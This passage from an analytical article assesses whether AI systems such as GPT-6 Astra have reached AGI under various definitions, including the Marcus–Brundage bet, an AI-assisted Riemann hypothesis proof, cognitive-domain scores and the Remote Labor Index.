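| Learn almost any new video game | Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results | met |
| Write legal briefs without inventing cases | Astra formatted a contract in a demonstration | untested |
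| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Astra scored 74.1% on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark | untested |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Little either way | untested |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Little either way | untested |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | met |
| Convert proofs into a checkable form | Checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis | met |

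A strict judge would mark all ten tasks as untested, because nobody appears to have run any of them as worded. A generous judge would mark four as met and six as untested. Neither judge could reach a verdict yet. For a yes, the strict judge would need eight passes and the generous judge four more. Three clear failures would mean a no from both.

Some of the generous marks are doubtful. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are short and simple compared with most commercial video games, but the task covers "almost any" game. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI struggled to learn a complex board game from experience. That was before Astra, so somebody should repeat the test.

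Hallucinations could still make the biography task difficult. If an obituary contains 30 factual claims and each has an independent 4.2% chance of being invented, only 28% of obituaries would be free of invented claims ($0.958^{30}$). The real success rate could be much higher, because OpenAI's 4.2% rate may not measure the chance that a single claim is invented, and the task forbids only "obvious" hallucinations.

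The evidence of legal ability is even weaker. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a video in which Astra formats a contract while doing other jobs, but a lawyer would look for quite different skills in a brief.

The three tasks that require books, screenplays and discoveries are probably the hardest, and they are the only ones that must be done "with little or no human involvement". If AI failed all three, it could complete at most seven tasks and Brundage would lose. The autumn's mathematics therefore matters a great deal to the bet.

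#### Does the Riemann proof count as a discovery?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859. The communities that maintain Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, verified the proof the next day.

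The problem is undoubtedly important, but the requirement for little or no human involvement is harder to meet. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Alpöge's account. Alpöge chose the approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the right version of the problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude clearly did much of the work, but this was still a collaboration.

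Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the proof doesn't mean AGI has arrived, since AGI wouldn't have needed a mathematician to guide it. That is a good argument about this task, because the task's wording excludes human guidance, but a weaker one about AGI. Hardly any human could have proved the hypothesis alone, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

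The task also requires a discovery to be "paradigm-shifting". Marcus wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques or concepts, and he complained that it was 250,000 pages long. Alpöge describes new ideas from Fourier analysis and a suggestion by Claude that he expected to astonish other mathematicians. Three days after Marcus's post, a much shorter version appeared, with 76,000 lines of Lean instead of 17 million. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports computer checks of that version. Mathematicians will probably need more than a few weeks to decide whether the ideas change their field.

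The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, has a similar problem. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute considers formal verification insufficient under its rules because mathematicians must also understand the proof and it must gain broad acceptance. The proof is correct even if it hasn't earned the prize yet, and it can likewise be a great achievement for AI without meeting the bet's wording.

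The Navier–Stokes solution may be better evidence, since OpenAI says its internal model generated the proof. The bet allows any AI system, so it doesn't matter that the model wasn't Astra. The judges would need to know how much OpenAI's researchers helped.

The Marcus–Brundage judges might also consider the mathematician Daniel Litt's 2025 bet with Tamay Besiroglu. Litt bet that AI wouldn't be able, within five years, to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics* at $100,000 or less each. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported in August 2026 that he had conceded. A good *Annals* paper doesn't have to shift a paradigm, but the $100,000 limit is well within the $1 million of computing that the judges are to use as a guide.

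Whether AI meets the discovery criterion is best left open. A judge who gives more weight to the importance of the results will be inclined to say it does, but one who reads "little or no human involvement" literally will first want to know how much people contributed to the Navier–Stokes result.

#### Formalising proofs looks closer to done

Marcus and Brundage didn't include the phrase about human involvement in the task on formalising proofs, so Alpöge's guidance is less of an obstacle here. He and Claude formalised the whole Riemann argument without assuming any unproved results, and Astra did the same kind of work for Navier–Stokes.

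These cases differ from the agreed test in other ways. The 20 papers in the test will come from different areas of mathematics. Claude helped to find the Riemann argument before formalising it, so it didn't have to work out what another author had left unsaid. On the other hand, few of the 20 papers will be nearly as long.

Marcus points out that the Riemann proof relied on Lean and its library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, and that fields such as biology and business have nothing like it. This is a good reason not to expect the same progress in every field, but it doesn't count against AI on this task, which presupposes the library. Somebody could probably settle this criterion by running the test on the 20 papers, and AI seems likely to pass.

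In his September post, Marcus expected Astra to do best in fields where answers can be verified. The results since then mostly fit that prediction. They provide little evidence about films, books or obituaries, so the bet can remain undecided even though his prediction has mostly held.

### The ten cognitive domains

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus is one of thirty-three authors who proposed scoring AI on ten cognitive domains, but when Huang made his claim, Marcus pointed to the bet instead. The bet predates that proposal, so he didn't invent a harder test in response to Astra. It is still worth checking whether the ten domains would have given a different answer.

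Nobody appears to have published a score for Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) still cited GPT-5's 57% as the score of the most capable system tested. If Astra kept all of GPT-5's points, its total would be between 57% and 100%.

One domain may be enough to decide the claim. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, and Astra doesn't seem to have solved the problem. Forrester says that what Astra learns in a game "dies with the run", and Huxiu reports that Astra invents its own notation for a game but can't build on it in later tasks. If Astra's storage score is still zero, its total can't be higher than 90%, so it would miss a 100% threshold but could technically still meet one of 90%.

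Both observations come from games, not from the memory tests. A version of Astra that saved notes between sessions might earn some of the ten points. It would need all ten to reach 100%, so AGI has probably not arrived under this definition.

### Most economically valuable work

The obvious definition for Brockman to use was the one in OpenAI's charter, outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". The Remote Labor Index partly tests this by giving AI agents real paid freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a professional's.

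In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported index scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. If "most" means more than half of the projects, Astra was far short when Brockman and Huang spoke. Fable 5.2 is about nine points short, a gap that could close in about three months if progress continued at the past year's average pace.

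The index counts matching a professional as a success, which makes it easier to meet in that respect than the charter, whose standard is "outperform". But a slightly worse result counts as a failure even if it costs far less, and this makes the index harder to meet. The index also excludes work that people can't do remotely. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, so even a much larger index would involve choices about which work to include.

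### Definitions that give a yes

Forrester, a business research firm, published a definition in August 2025 that Astra meets. The definition asks for software that acts autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Forrester scored Astra on those three abilities:

- Astra wrote its own software libraries in the middle of the ARC-AGI-3 games, which counts as building tools.
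- It learned within a session, though only just well enough and with help from OpenAI's setup.
- Collaboration was the weakest, because current models clarify goals through conversation "if unreliably".

Forrester had at least written its criteria down a year in advance, but a system could reach its lowest stage of AGI without meeting its definition of AGI. The definition requires autonomous action across domains, while the lowest stage, "competent" AGI, works within a specific domain under close supervision.

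Under other definitions, the question could have been answered without Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that AGI arrived when machines acquired language, because a model that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Several older models would pass if language were the only criterion. Joscha Bach, an AGI pioneer, says a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the whole internet to learn what it knows. If that kind of efficiency were the only criterion, Astra would fail however well it did on everything else.

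Huxiu argues that AGI hasn't arrived, because if it had, people would no longer be disputing it. But people disagree partly because they use different definitions, and a better model wouldn't make Bach and Agüera y Arcas agree on one. They could argue just as much about a system that passed nine lists out of ten.

The table applies the procedure to the definitions discussed here, using evidence up to early December 2026. For Metaculus' easier question, it uses Mollick's count of three criteria met and treats the Atari game as untested.

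| Definition | Rule | System | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastery of language | One criterion | Earlier language models | Yes, years before Astra |
| Forrester's three abilities | All three, with low cutoffs | GPT-6 Astra | Yes, by Forrester's scoring |
| Tests listed by AGI Society | Any one | GPT-6 Astra | Yes, if earlier GPT results or the adapted ARC-AGI-3 setup count |
| Tests listed by AGI Society | All | GPT-6 Astra without a robot | No, because of the Coffee Test |
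| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | Eight of ten | Any AI system, with limits on combining several | Open, with zero to four met |
| Metaculus' easier question | All four | A single system | Open, with one criterion left |
| Ten cognitive domains | 100% | GPT-6 Astra | Probably no, because of long-term memory |
| Ten cognitive domains | 90% | GPT-6 Astra | Open, but it would need nearly full marks elsewhere |
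| OpenAI's charter, using the Remote Labor Index | More than half | GPT-6 Astra | No, at about 21% |
| OpenAI's charter, using the Remote Labor Index | More than half | Claude Fable 5.2 | No, at 41.3% |
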